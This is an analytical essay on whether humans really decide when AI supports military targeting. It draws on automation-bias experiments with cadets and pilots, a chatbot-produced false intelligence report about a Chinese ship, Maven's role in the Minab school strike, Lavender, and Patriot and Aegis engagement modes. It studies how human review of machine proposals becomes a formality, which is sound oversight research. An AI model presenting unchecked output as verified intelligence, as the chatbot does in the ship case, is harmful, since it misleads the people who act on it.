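These patterns are real but weak. The basic statistical model, which includes the difficulty of the round, the type of adviser and the participant's practice score, explains only about 2 percent of the variation in who changed an answer. The practice scores are a bigger problem. On average, participants identified 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, or 53 percent, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. Many evidently could do little more than guess, and it is hard to call people biased for taking advice in that position. This limits what we can learn from the experiment about trained operators.

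### West Point cadets and civilians

Trained operators are harder to recruit, but in May 2025 Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to a group more like them, 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets were all taking a compulsory course in international relations, so the invitation reached students of every subject, and 45 percent of those invited completed the survey.

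Kahn and colleagues report two measures of how often participants changed their answers and do not reconcile them. Their summary statistics give 23 percent for civilians and 14 percent for cadets, but their comparison of kinds of advice gives 11.6 and 6.5 percent. The table uses the first pair, which matches the 23 percent for the full sample of 9,000. By either measure, cadets changed their answers roughly 40 percent less often.

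| | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Practice aircraft identified correctly | 52% | 77% |
| Rounds with advice in which the participant changed the first answer | 23% | 14% |
| Wrong AI advice followed, as a share of the easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Wrong AI advice followed, as a share of the easier rounds in which that advice was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Right AI advice "rejected", as a share of the easier rounds with AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

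The last three rows cover only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves. "Followed" means that a participant changed an answer to match the advice. The figures of 9.0 percent for civilians (143 cases) and 3.9 percent for cadets (20 cases) understate how often participants followed wrong advice when they got it, because the totals include rounds in which the algorithm was right.

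The figures of 18.2 percent for civilians and 8.3 percent for cadets are closer to what a commander would want to know, which is the chance that a wrong recommendation will change someone's answer. They come from a statistical model that adjusts for practice score, AI background, trust in AI, age and sex. After that adjustment, a cadet's odds of following wrong advice were about 60 percent lower than a civilian's. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because there were so few cases. But the 95 percent confidence interval for cadets runs from 4.4 to 12.1 percent and the one for civilians starts at 15.0 percent, so the two don't overlap.

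The figures for rejected advice are much less convincing. Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets and civilians were equally prone to algorithm aversion, which was far more common than automation bias in both groups. But their totals suggest that the aversion count included many people who agreed with the algorithm from the start.

The 702 civilians each played five easier rounds, or 3,510 in all. An algorithm gave the advice in four of the nine conditions, which makes about 1,560 rounds. Kahn and colleagues describe selecting the rounds in which the AI advice contradicted the first answer, but they count 1,592, so they seem to have included every round with AI advice. The advice was correct in about half of the rounds, so the 718 "rejections" among civilians would mean that they turned down about nine in ten correct recommendations. The cadets' total implies nearly the same rate.

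People are unlikely to be that stubborn. Cadets had identified 77 percent of the practice aircraft correctly, so a correct recommendation would usually have matched what they already thought. Someone who answers "friendly", receives the advice "friendly" and keeps the answer has not rejected the advice. The two groups may still differ in how often they reject good advice, but one cannot tell from these totals. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that a person may keep an answer out of confidence in it rather than distrust of the algorithm.

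The description of the adviser also affected cadets more than civilians. By the second measure, cadets changed their answer in 8.5 percent of rounds when told the adviser had undergone extensive testing and in 4.6 percent when told it had not. For civilians, the figures were 11.7 and 11.4 percent. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust, which West Point tries to teach. But the tested adviser in the experiment was wrong just as often as the other, so the description was no guide to its accuracy. Relying on such a description is sensible if an army's testers are honest and thorough, but an operator who does so is trusting the testers and has not checked the advice.

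### How far do the results apply to real operators?

Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison can't prove that military training caused the cadets' better results. The cadets were already much better than the civilians at recognising the aircraft before any advice appeared. They had also scored higher on AI knowledge and experience, and 59 percent of them were studying science or engineering, compared with 36 percent of the civilians. The statistical model adjusts for several of these differences, but it can't adjust for every quality that West Point selects for when admitting students.

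The two groups also took the survey three years apart, the civilians in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time far more people had used AI chatbots. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising an aircraft by its wings is as hard as it was in 2022, and that the average person still knows little about AI. Their first point is sound, but the experiment also measures willingness to take an algorithm's advice, which three years of using chatbots could have raised or lowered. Surveying a new civilian sample would settle the matter fairly cheaply.

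The cadets, who were nearly 23 on average, were also not yet officers and had not spent years using a system that was usually right, an experience that tends to make people check less. They took a survey with a median length of 12 minutes, in which mistakes could not kill anyone and no radio calls interrupted them. Real operators would have stronger reasons to be careful but also more demands on their attention, which would push the results in opposite directions.

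The order of the three steps probably makes the participants look more independent than real operators would be. Every participant had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice, and saw that answer again before making a final choice. A Ukrainian drone crew sees the software's label on the live picture and may read it before forming any judgment about the vehicle. Every participant also looked at every aircraft, so the design leaves out errors of omission, in which an operator misses a target because the machine failed to flag it.

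### The USS Vincennes

People who ignore a machine's correct output can do as much harm as people who follow a wrong one. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues cite the case as an example of algorithm aversion. In their account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification in favor of their own wrong judgment.

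This probably overstates the computer's role. In the more usual account, Aegis had correct data but had not identified the aircraft. Its measurements showed that the aircraft was climbing, but members of the crew reported that it was descending towards the ship, and they took it for an Iranian F-14 fighter. If so, the machine had provided information support, and the crew had no machine verdict to reject but failed to take in altitude data that was available to them.

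The distinction matters because the two failures have different causes. A crew that distrusts its computer needs a reason to trust it, while better displays would do more for a crew that has lost track of what the computer shows. Naval displays of that period were poor at combining and presenting tactical information. The crew also had reason to fear the opposite mistake. A year earlier, the crew of the USS Stark had failed to recognise an attacking Iraqi aircraft as a threat, and the aircraft's missiles killed 37 sailors. After the two incidents, the US Navy made decision support a priority.

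The Vincennes case shows a weakness of information support, which leaves the decision with people even when they decide badly. The experiments that favour information support measured what happens when the machine is wrong. On the Vincennes the data were right, but the correct altitude did not interrupt the crew's mistaken belief. A plain message that the aircraft was probably civilian might have done so.

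### A false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. American forces would certainly want to stop such a cargo, and they began to plan an interception. CNN published the story on September 18 in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

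Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, relates CNN's account of how the report came about. An analyst at Special Operations Command queried a chatbot using intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other emissions) and misidentified the ship's cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report.

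Officials looked more closely at the report only just before the planned operation, according to the passage of CNN's story reproduced in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). They found that the analyst had produced it with the help of AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. Military planes were already in the air by then, and two of CNN's sources said armed personnel were preparing to board. The military called off the boarding. One source said the report was "entirely false" and had "almost started a war".

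The chatbot had no authority over the ship, and nothing in CNN's account suggests that it recommended a boarding. It only answered a factual question about the cargo. But few commanders would need further advice on what to do about nuclear components heading through a war zone, so that answer largely determined the response.

The error also became harder to see as it passed from person to person. The analyst knew that the claim came from a chatbot and could have compared it with the manifest data. The finished report presented the conclusion in the usual format, which, as Schuler notes, apparently made it look like conventional intelligence. Readers of such reports normally assume that an analyst has weighed the sources, but this analyst may have assumed that the chatbot had done so.

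It isn't clear why the analyst accepted the chatbot's answer. The officials who examined the underlying intelligence could tell that it was wrong. The analyst could perhaps have done the same, which would make this a case of automation bias. Defense One (2026) describes Wharton research that found a similar habit among ordinary users of such tools. They spent less and less time checking the answers and relied on the AI even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers called "cognitive surrender". That may have happened here, but an overworked analyst with no time to check would have produced the same report.

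The story relies on four anonymous sources. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that US Central Command did not immediately comment. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. Human analysts wrote false reports long before chatbots existed, and a single incident can't show whether AI has made such reports more common.

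People made the final decision, and it was correct. In that sense the case supports those who say that decision support keeps humans in charge. But the check came very late, and it seems to have depended on officials choosing to examine the basis for a report they had no reason to doubt. Another false report could easily reach officials who don't check. CNN found that different parts of the US military use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying what the systems produce.

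### When advice settles the decision

One way to find out who is deciding is to ask whether different advice on the same evidence would have led to a different decision. In the aircraft experiments, the researchers tested this directly by varying the advice at random. In the easier rounds, more than nine in ten wrong recommendations failed to change a cadet's answer, so the cadets were mostly deciding for themselves. In the case of the Chinese ship, there would presumably have been no alarm and no operation if the chatbot had answered "machine parts". The chatbot's answer had determined what the military would do until officials examined the underlying intelligence.

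The main difference is that the cadets could see a picture of the aircraft and knew which features to look for, whereas the people preparing to board the ship had somebody else's summary. The harder rounds of the experiment fall between these two cases, because one feature was completely hidden and participants could not verify the advice, only decide how far to trust it. Kahn and colleagues reasonably left these rounds out when they counted errors, since it would be unfair to blame people for missing what they could not see. But a vehicle under a camouflage net in poor drone video is more like the harder rounds, so 8 percent is probably an optimistic estimate for real targeting.

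Decision support can also reduce the number of people who know the evidence at first hand. Kahn and colleagues cite research on the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which used the Maven Smart System to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The earlier cell needed more than 2,000 support staff, while the corps needed 20 people. Those 20 may make better decisions than their predecessors, but they can't have read everything that 2,000 people read. They depend on the software to choose what they see, and they would find it hard to notice an error in that selection.

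Sometimes the organisation has already decided for the operator. If standard procedure requires operators to accept the software's identification, an operator who accepts a wrong one is following orders, not showing automation bias. Kahn and colleagues hold the senior officers who wrote the procedure responsible for such errors. A less explicit version of the same rule exists wherever operators must give a reason for rejecting the software's advice but not for accepting it.

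A person advised by a machine still makes the decision when they can see the evidence behind the advice, have the skill and time to judge that evidence, and are free to reject the advice. The Ukrainian reviewers who publish a classification together with the imagery give a commander who doubts the label the chance to look at the vehicle. Without the imagery, the commander can still refuse to attack but has little basis for deciding whether to do so.

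## When the machine needs approval, is the approval a decision?

Under management by consent, no attack can proceed without the operator's approval, so the operator formally has complete control. But the operator receives a finished proposal, and approving one takes far less work than preparing one.

### One approval, step by step

Suppose that software analysing a drone's video proposes an attack on a truck beside a farm building. By the time the proposal reaches the operator, the machine has already picked this truck out of hundreds of vehicles, labelled it a missile launcher, fixed its position, matched it with a weapon and put it at the top of the queue. It has also selected the pictures that go with the proposal. Real systems differ in how many of these steps they automate, but some already automate several. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior US officials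 who said that the Maven Smart System identified top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons.

The operator sees a still image, a label, a map, the proposed weapon and two buttons. Ten minutes earlier, the video may have shown a farmer unloading hay from the truck in the image, but the operator has to suspect that such footage exists and then find it. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) describes the same difficulty with flight computers as looking through a keyhole. The computer holds a lot of data but displays very little of it at once, so pilots have to realise that they need an item and remember where it is.

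Approving the attack takes one click, while refusing may mean entering a reason, asking for a second look from a drone that is busy elsewhere, and explaining to a commander why a launcher got away. If the operator refuses and the truck was a launcher that later fires, everyone will know who let it go, but if the operator approves and it was a farm truck, the error may never come to light. In O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), a Newsweek analysis, the former US government adviser Larry Lewis says the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards.

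After the click, the proposal may go to a crew who examine the target again and can decline to fire, in which case the crew makes the final decision. If the approval goes straight to the weapon, the operator makes it. The designers also need to decide how long an approval lasts. If it has no expiry time and the truck drives into a village five minutes after the click, the machine will still attack unless somebody cancels, and the operator is now managing it by exception.

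### What would make it a decision?

An approval is a decision if the operator could have refused because of something about the target. As with advice, the operator needs time, evidence and the authority to refuse. The evidence must also be independent of the machine, and the operator must have a real chance of refusing.

A research review cited by Olson found that people making judgments under time pressure consider less information, or consider it more superficially, and tend to stick to one strategy. For an operator with a long queue, the easiest strategy is to read the label and click to approve.

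Evidence is independent if it can be right when the machine is wrong. Live video is independent if the operator can make out what it shows, but a second screen that draws on the same database is not. A second person may not help much either. Olson reports that a second pilot catches relatively few errors, because both pilots understand the situation and the automation in similar ways. In another study he cites, pilots often followed risky suggestions from a flight-planning aid that did not account for where dangerous weather was heading.

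An operator can have the formal authority to refuse but find it hard to use in practice. Olson writes that pilots lose authority when the machine physically blocks them, when its reasoning is too complex for them to assess, and when changing its instructions is too difficult. In one study of pilots, more than 75 percent of the reported problems with overriding automation involved reprogramming it rather than taking over by hand. A targeting operator would be in a similar position if the software let them reject a whole strike plan but made it hard to remove one building from it.

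It is harder to tell from outside whether operators have a real chance of refusing. An operator who approves 99 of 100 proposals may be checking carefully, if 99 are correct, or not checking at all. The approval rate is the same in both cases, so researchers again have to plant errors and count the refusals.

### Thirty pilots and eight descents

In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) studied 30 Boeing 757 pilots. Each pilot flew eight descents while responding to clearances, which are instructions from air traffic controllers. Every descent contained a different conflict, which the pilot could resolve by refusing or intervening. Pilots often failed to notice the conflict, especially under time pressure, and so let the machine go ahead.

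Olson and Sarter (1999), in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, distinguish two kinds of conflict. In a goal conflict, the clearance itself is wrong. It may break another restriction on the flight or be impossible, like an instruction to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the clearance is acceptable but the automation carries it out in a way the pilot does not expect. Pilots were particularly bad at detecting implementation conflicts, most of all when the automation did more than they expected.

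For example, when a pilot enters a different landing runway in the 757's flight computer, the computer deletes the altitude restrictions stored for the approach, because a new runway often means landing from the opposite direction. If the controller has only moved the aircraft to a parallel runway, the restrictions still apply. A pilot who confirms that the new runway is correct may well descend without noticing that the computer has deleted the restrictions.

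Olson and Sarter attribute the missed conflicts to poor feedback from the automation and to pilots' difficulty predicting what it would do. Pilots mostly check that the machine is doing what they asked, so they have no reason to look for actions they did not request. Olson reports that nearly 25 percent of the pilots who opened a page with the information they needed still missed the error, because the page was cluttered with similar numbers. The rest found it, so access to the information did help.

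One version of the system loaded clearances into the flight computer automatically. Pilots who used it knew less about the current state of their aircraft and were less likely to notice an instruction to "descend" to a higher altitude. When the aircraft then climbed, they reacted late or wrongly, for instance by trying to diagnose an autopilot fault. A pilot who enters an altitude by hand presumably thinks about the number at least briefly.

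Olson's 1999 dissertation, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, also reports that pilots with high trust in air traffic control detected conflicts less well, which makes sense, since they had less reason to question a clearance. More surprisingly, low trust in the automation also went with poor detection, so telling operators to distrust the machine may not make them better at catching its errors. Pilots with 600 to 1,500 hours in the aircraft were the least likely to notice the automation's errors, perhaps because they had forgotten some of their training and had not yet learned enough on the job to replace it. This last result is tentative because the experiment included so few pilots.

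### Which role do pilots prefer?

Olson and Sarter also surveyed 206 airline pilots about how they wanted to work with automation. The pilots strongly preferred management by consent, most often because it kept them in control. They moved towards management by exception when time pressure or workload was high, or when the task was less critical. Automation had surprised 78.2 percent of them at some point, and many found it too easy or too difficult to override, or both.

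The surveyed pilots were therefore most willing to give up consent under time pressure, which is also when the pilots in the simulator used it badly. That preference is reasonable for a minor task, because asking for approval mainly adds delay if the pilot almost never refuses. Targeting, however, often combines extreme time pressure with very high stakes. The surveyed pilots shifted towards management by exception when time was short and towards management by consent when the stakes were high. We can't learn from a survey about flying which of these should count for more when the machine's proposal is to kill someone.

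### From the cockpit to targeting

The most useful finding for targeting is probably that people miss the machine's extra actions. An operator who approves an attack on a headquarters will check that the headquarters is on the map, but may not notice that the software has also included the building next door. The finding about trust in controllers should also apply, because a targeting operator often works from a list that another agency has already checked.

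Several differences suggest that targeting operators would do worse than the pilots. A pilot knows what a normal descent looks like, whereas an operator may never have seen the proposed target before. If a pilot approves a wrong altitude, the instruments show the error within seconds, and there is usually time to correct it. An operator may not learn of an error until after the explosion. The experiment also put a conflict in every descent, which could have made the pilots more suspicious than they would be on an ordinary flight.

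Other differences favour the operator. A clear video of a truck is easier to judge than a page of numbers, and the experiment used conflicts designed to test the pilots, so it doesn't show how often people miss ordinary errors. The pilots' results therefore can't be applied directly to a weapon, but they show that trained professionals with the power to refuse can approve a wrong proposal because they haven't noticed the error.

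### A thousand targets in 24 hours

The first day's total of more than 1,000 targets in Iran averages one every 86 seconds. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review the intelligence.

But 86 seconds is the interval between targets, and many people can review targets at the same time. Suppose a proper check takes 20 minutes, enough to find a recent satellite image, compare it with an older one and consult the no-strike list. A thousand checks would take about 333 hours, or 42 eight-hour shifts. The table shows the totals under different assumptions, with shifts rounded up.

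| 1,000 targets in one day | Hours of checking | Eight-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|
| All new, one 20-minute check each | 333 | 42 |
| All new, two separate 20-minute checks each | 667 | 84 |
| 900 approved earlier and not rechecked, 100 new | 33 | 5 |
| 900 approved earlier and rechecked for 5 minutes each, 100 new | 108 | 14 |

Forty-two shifts is not much for a command running a war. Fourteen people at their desks around the clock could do the work, so the number of targets alone doesn't make blind approval unavoidable. The problem arises when a command uses software both to raise the number of targets and to cut staff. If 20 people, the size of the US Army cell that worked with Maven before the war, shared 1,000 checks in a single shift, they would have less than ten minutes for each, even with no breaks or other duties.

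The last two rows matter most for the opening day of a planned campaign. Planners may have approved many of the targets months or years earlier, with plenty of time for each. This leaves much less work on the day, but the evidence is older, and a building's use may have changed since the approval. Rechecking those 900 targets at five minutes each takes 75 hours of work, so it is tempting to skip the recheck on a busy day.

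According to O'Connor, the total had reached 13,000 by the end of the first month, or roughly 400 targets a day after the first day. At 20 minutes each, checking them would take about 17 shifts a day. Staff had probably found more of these later targets during the war, and no one had carefully checked those earlier.

### The Maven Smart System

Maven, the American military's main targeting software, runs on a platform made by Palantir. It combines intelligence from many sources in one program, where staff plan strikes by clicking, dragging and dropping, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Work that used to take hours or days now takes minutes. Maven has spread well beyond targeting, and Keating (2026) notes in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* that it is nicknamed the Pentagon's "everything app".

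Maven also uses general-purpose AI models. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Anthropic's model Claude was part of Maven at the start of the war and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The number of targets struck was similar, but the two lists may have differed, so commanders did not necessarily accept every suggestion.

Used in this way, Maven provides decision support. The same platform can also work by consent. Rozouvan's article for the defence publisher Janes, *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, draws on conversations with Palantir representatives in May 2026. It reports that parts of the process can be automated to the point where an operator approves a target and the system connects the sensor to the weapon. In trials, a soldier on the ground approved targeting information and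 passed it on with a phone or tablet. Polly Scully, who leads Palantir's UK defence work, told Janes that a human remains in the loop but that the military can choose how far to automate, within the law.

In one example from Palantir, the platform sends a target to an aircraft's fire-control computer over Link 16, a military data network. The pilot only has to confirm the engagement by releasing the missile. The pilot has the final say but may have no picture of the target and little time to ask for one, and so may rely on the person who approved it earlier. That person probably had better evidence but may have relied on the pilot to provide a last check.

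This account comes from the company that sells the system and describes what the platform can do. It shows that a military may be able to move from decision support to management by consent just by changing settings in software it already owns, but it is not evidence that American forces connected sensors to weapons in this way in Iran.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that an American airstrike with two cruise missiles had killed 157 people there, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts range from 156 to more than 170. US officials have confirmed American involvement to several news organisations.

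The site's history is also fairly well established. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, and Just Security, a US law and policy journal, notes that the same block still contains buildings used by the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The New York Times (2026) reported that, over the years, three public entrances, a sports field painted on asphalt, and blue and pink walls had been added to the school. People briefed on the preliminary findings told the newspaper that the Defense Intelligence Agency's coding still labelled the school as a military target when the information reached Central Command, the headquarters running the war.

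Some analysts had noticed the changes. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, summarises a Bloomberg investigation in which officials said this information never entered the main targeting database. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, similarly describes a missed note from an analyst and computer systems that did not exchange data.

Sources disagree about how much AI contributed. Bloomberg's sources said that Maven included the site among its recommended targets and that some Central Command staff had too much confidence in its recommendations. Semafor's sources blamed people rather than AI. According to CNN's sources, cited in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts about outdated intelligence, but officials,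 for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to verify it again. If both Bloomberg and CNN are right, staff relied too heavily on the software's recommendations while disregarding its warnings.

These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. An old record supplied the wrong label, Maven passed it on quickly, and people accepted it. It is much less clear whether a slower process without AI would have caught the mistake, because planners using the same record might also have listed the school. Lewis told O'Connor that unchallenged false assumptions often lead to civilian casualties, and that AI which copies existing military tasks can speed up this type of error.

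Independent evidence was the condition for a real decision that was most clearly missing. Semafor points out that reviewers with the outdated information had little reason to doubt that the area was a military target unless they compared current satellite photos with older ones. Many officers normally share responsibility for verifying a target, but if they all consult the same record, they are in effect repeating one check. A few minutes with a recent image might have saved the school, though more time with the same record would probably have changed nothing. According to Bloomberg's sources, the military's civilian-harm specialists, who might have asked for such an image, did not assess the site before the strike.

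The Pentagon began an independent investigation of the Iran school strike in March and interviewed service members involved, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) covers calls in July to publish the findings. In October Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections, and the findings were still unpublished on 26 November, more than three weeks after the vote. Most of what is known about the decision therefore comes from anonymous officials. The public still doesn't know who approved the strike, what that person saw or how long the review took.

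David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He is probably right, and nothing in Bloomberg's account contradicts him. But that human could have relied only on the incorrect record. Keating reports that Palantir has since changed Maven to recheck its underlying intelligence before it recommends a target.

### Lavender

The best-known claim that approval had become a formality concerns Lavender, software that the Israeli military used in Gaza to identify suspected members of Hamas. The Israeli outlet +972 Magazine reported that early in the war, personnel often served as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender's output, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10 percent of the time. Early reports said that operators had only seconds to review each target.

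The Israeli military denied this account. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence sources and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by the journalist Elizabeth Dwoskin in 2024, conclude that the reports of reviews lasting seconds were likely incorrect. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept under their rules of engagement.

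This correction changes who was deciding, but is only partly reassuring. Longer reviews would give operators more chance to catch mistakes, but membership of an armed group is much harder to verify from a picture than the type of a vehicle. An operator checking a name may have little evidence beyond the intelligence that Lavender used. If commanders had already settled how much uncertainty was acceptable, they had made an important part of each decision before operators saw any names. An operator who then rejected a name only because the evidence seemed weak would be overruling the commander's threshold, which operators don't usually have the authority to do.

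## When the machine acts unless stopped, can a person stop it in time?

Under management by exception, the operator controls an engagement only during the veto window. Before the window closes, the operator has to notice the machine's warning, understand what the machine is about to attack, decide whether the attack is a mistake, and operate the right control. The command then has to reach the weapon in time.

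To stop the machine, a person has to notice the problem, understand it, decide to intervene and send the command, and any of these steps can use up all the time available. Noticing is hard after hours of watching an uneventful screen. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, an account of his 35 years as a psychologist working on the missile system, quotes a general who asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Understanding takes longer if the operator has lost track of the situation and has to piece it together from the display. Deciding takes longer if stopping the machine requires a superior's permission. The control may be several menus deep, and the command may never arrive if the radio link is jammed.

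### Three engagements in ten seconds

Suppose an air defence system warns its operator ten seconds before it fires. The operator needs one second to notice the warning, three to understand it and one to decide whether to stop the system. Pressing the stop button and transmitting the command take half a second each, so the whole process takes six seconds.

Now suppose three engagements appear at once. The operator finishes the first check after 6 seconds and would finish the second after 12, two seconds too late, so the second and third engagements go ahead unchecked. Under management by consent, the operator would work at the same speed, but those two engagements would wait for approval until 12 and 18 seconds after they appeared. The table shows the consequences for each kind of object.

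| If the two unchecked objects are | Management by exception | Management by consent |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming missiles | The machine fires at them in time | They may hit before the operator approves |
| Friendly aircraft | The machine fires at them | They are safe while they wait |

When several engagements appear together, the number that one operator can check is the length of the window divided by the time per check, rounded down. A second operator, or a check that takes five seconds instead of six, would raise the total here to two. Checking all three would require an 18-second window or a check of just over three seconds. An operator who looks up five seconds late can't check any of them. The same operator could easily check all three if they were spread over a minute, so average workload is a poor guide to whether the veto will work in a sudden attack.

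Designers can add a button that stops everything. Pressing it takes only one decision, but it also stops the defence against any real missiles among the three.

The delay can be much longer when several people have to pass on the order to stop. In December 2024 the American cruiser USS Gettysburg was defending ships in the Red Sea against Houthi missiles and drones when it fired at two US Navy jets returning to their carrier. The captain had decided to shoot, so this was not management by exception, but someone still had to order a stop. Seck's *Five minutes of chaos* reports the Navy's finding that the officer in charge of the watch gave no order to hold fire for almost five minutes, although a voice on the radio had said "Stop shooting at us." Both missiles left the ship within about a minute. The first jet's crew ejected before the missile struck, and the second missile passed just behind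 the other jet. Some people called for a ceasefire, but according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, others ignored or did not hear the calls.

### Too early or too late

Operators could make better use of a short window if they stepped in at the first sign of trouble. Dekker and Woods found out why that is difficult when they studied a proposed air traffic system in which pilots would choose their own routes and controllers would intervene only when something went wrong. The researchers gathered four controllers, averaging nearly 14 years' experience, with a pilot and a flight dispatcher around a mock radar display. In the incident they presented, two streams of traffic were crossing when one aircraft lost its radio and its altitude reports stopped. Its crew had just reported that they were starting to climb.

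One controller wanted to take control of all the incoming aircraft immediately. Another said this would be "a mad scramble", and a third said the proposed spacing might be twice what was necessary. Requiring every pilot to announce each manoeuvre would overwhelm a busy controller with messages. Taking over only the leading aircraft would create two sets of rules in the same airspace, and a general warning would help little when nobody knew where the silent aircraft was going. One controller finally asked whether they had to do anything at all, and the group never agreed on a plan.

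Dekker and Woods call this a double bind. A controller who intervenes early has little evidence to justify it, and has to restrict many aircraft because it isn't yet clear which ones are in danger. Waiting produces better evidence but leaves the controller little time to take over a deteriorating situation. Experience may not solve the problem, because controllers who intervene early can't find out whether they needed to. Controllers may gradually wait longer until a close call frightens them into intervening earlier again.

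The session involved six people and an imaginary system, so it can't show how often real controllers would fail. But the researchers set no time limit, which should have made agreement easier. Dekker and Woods also cite a 1976 report on newly automated steel plants, where supervisors were unsure how their actions would interfere with the automatic corrections and often let faults grow.

Dekker and Woods argue that an alarm telling the operator when to step in only moves the decision into the device, where somebody has to set a threshold that will usually be too low or too high. Suppose a weapon alerts its operator whenever the software's confidence that a target is hostile is below a threshold. With a threshold of 99 percent, the operator may get more alerts than anyone can check. With one of 70 percent, the machine will attack a friendly aircraft without an alert if the software classifies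 it as hostile with 75 percent confidence. Either way, an engineer has decided when the operator should question the classification, perhaps years earlier and without knowing what else would be in the sky.

### Why air defences have an automatic mode

Armed forces accept these problems mainly because some attacks leave so little time to respond. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers three kilometres in ten seconds. Fortune (2024) notes that Houthi fire had at times left American sailors only seconds to decide. Many air and missile defence systems therefore have one mode that needs a person's approval to fire and another that doesn't.

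Phalanx, for example, is a radar-guided gun that warships carry as a last defence against missiles. It can search, track and fire by itself, or wait to fire until an operator presses a button.

Patriot's semi-automatic mode uses management by consent, and its automatic mode uses management by exception. Crews can choose different modes for different threats. In either mode they can abort an interceptor in flight, so they can still veto an engagement for some time after launch. Hawley complains that automatic mode is nearly all-or-nothing, with few points at which an operator can influence an engagement.

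A Patriot engineer said that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where there are many more aircraft and ambiguous tracks. When the US Army introduced Patriot in the 1980s, its guidance ruled out automatic mode. Later upgrades let Patriot engage ballistic missiles, a task that needed more automation than semi-automatic mode provided, and crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991. Kahn and colleagues report that by 2002 official guidance made automatic engagement the default.

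The US Navy's Aegis system offers finer control. *Army of None* (Scharre, 2018) describes four settings and says that only Auto-Special lets the system fire without further human action. Auto SM still needs a person to fire, despite its name. The ship's captain can apply different settings to different threats, for instance by requiring approval to fire at aircraft but not at cruise missiles.

Scharre watched an experienced crew demonstrate the settings in a simulator. A manual shot took less than a minute, a semi-automatic shot took less than half as long, and an Auto-Special shot took only a few seconds. Even in Auto-Special, an officer kept a hand on the key that controlled power to the weapons, turning it on for the shot and off straight afterwards. While the key is off, this works like management by consent, because nothing fires until somebody turns it. But the person who turns the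 key approves whatever the computer is about to do, so they have to know what that is.

### The Tornado

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. The evidence suggests that the first aircraft was not shot down in automatic mode, although lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) list that mode with the note "Shoot-downs believed to be in this mode".

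At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters. The computer's criteria for such missiles were so broad that a jet coming in to land met them. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), they covered the many anti-radiation missiles in use worldwide rather than those Iraq was known to have.

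The crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile heading straight at them. They queried the target's identification transponder, which should reply with a code that marks an aircraft as friendly, and got no answer. The transponder had a fault, most likely in its power supply, that the airmen flying the aircraft didn't know about. The missile battery also lacked the codes for a simpler, unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used, although a transponder without power could not have answered that either.

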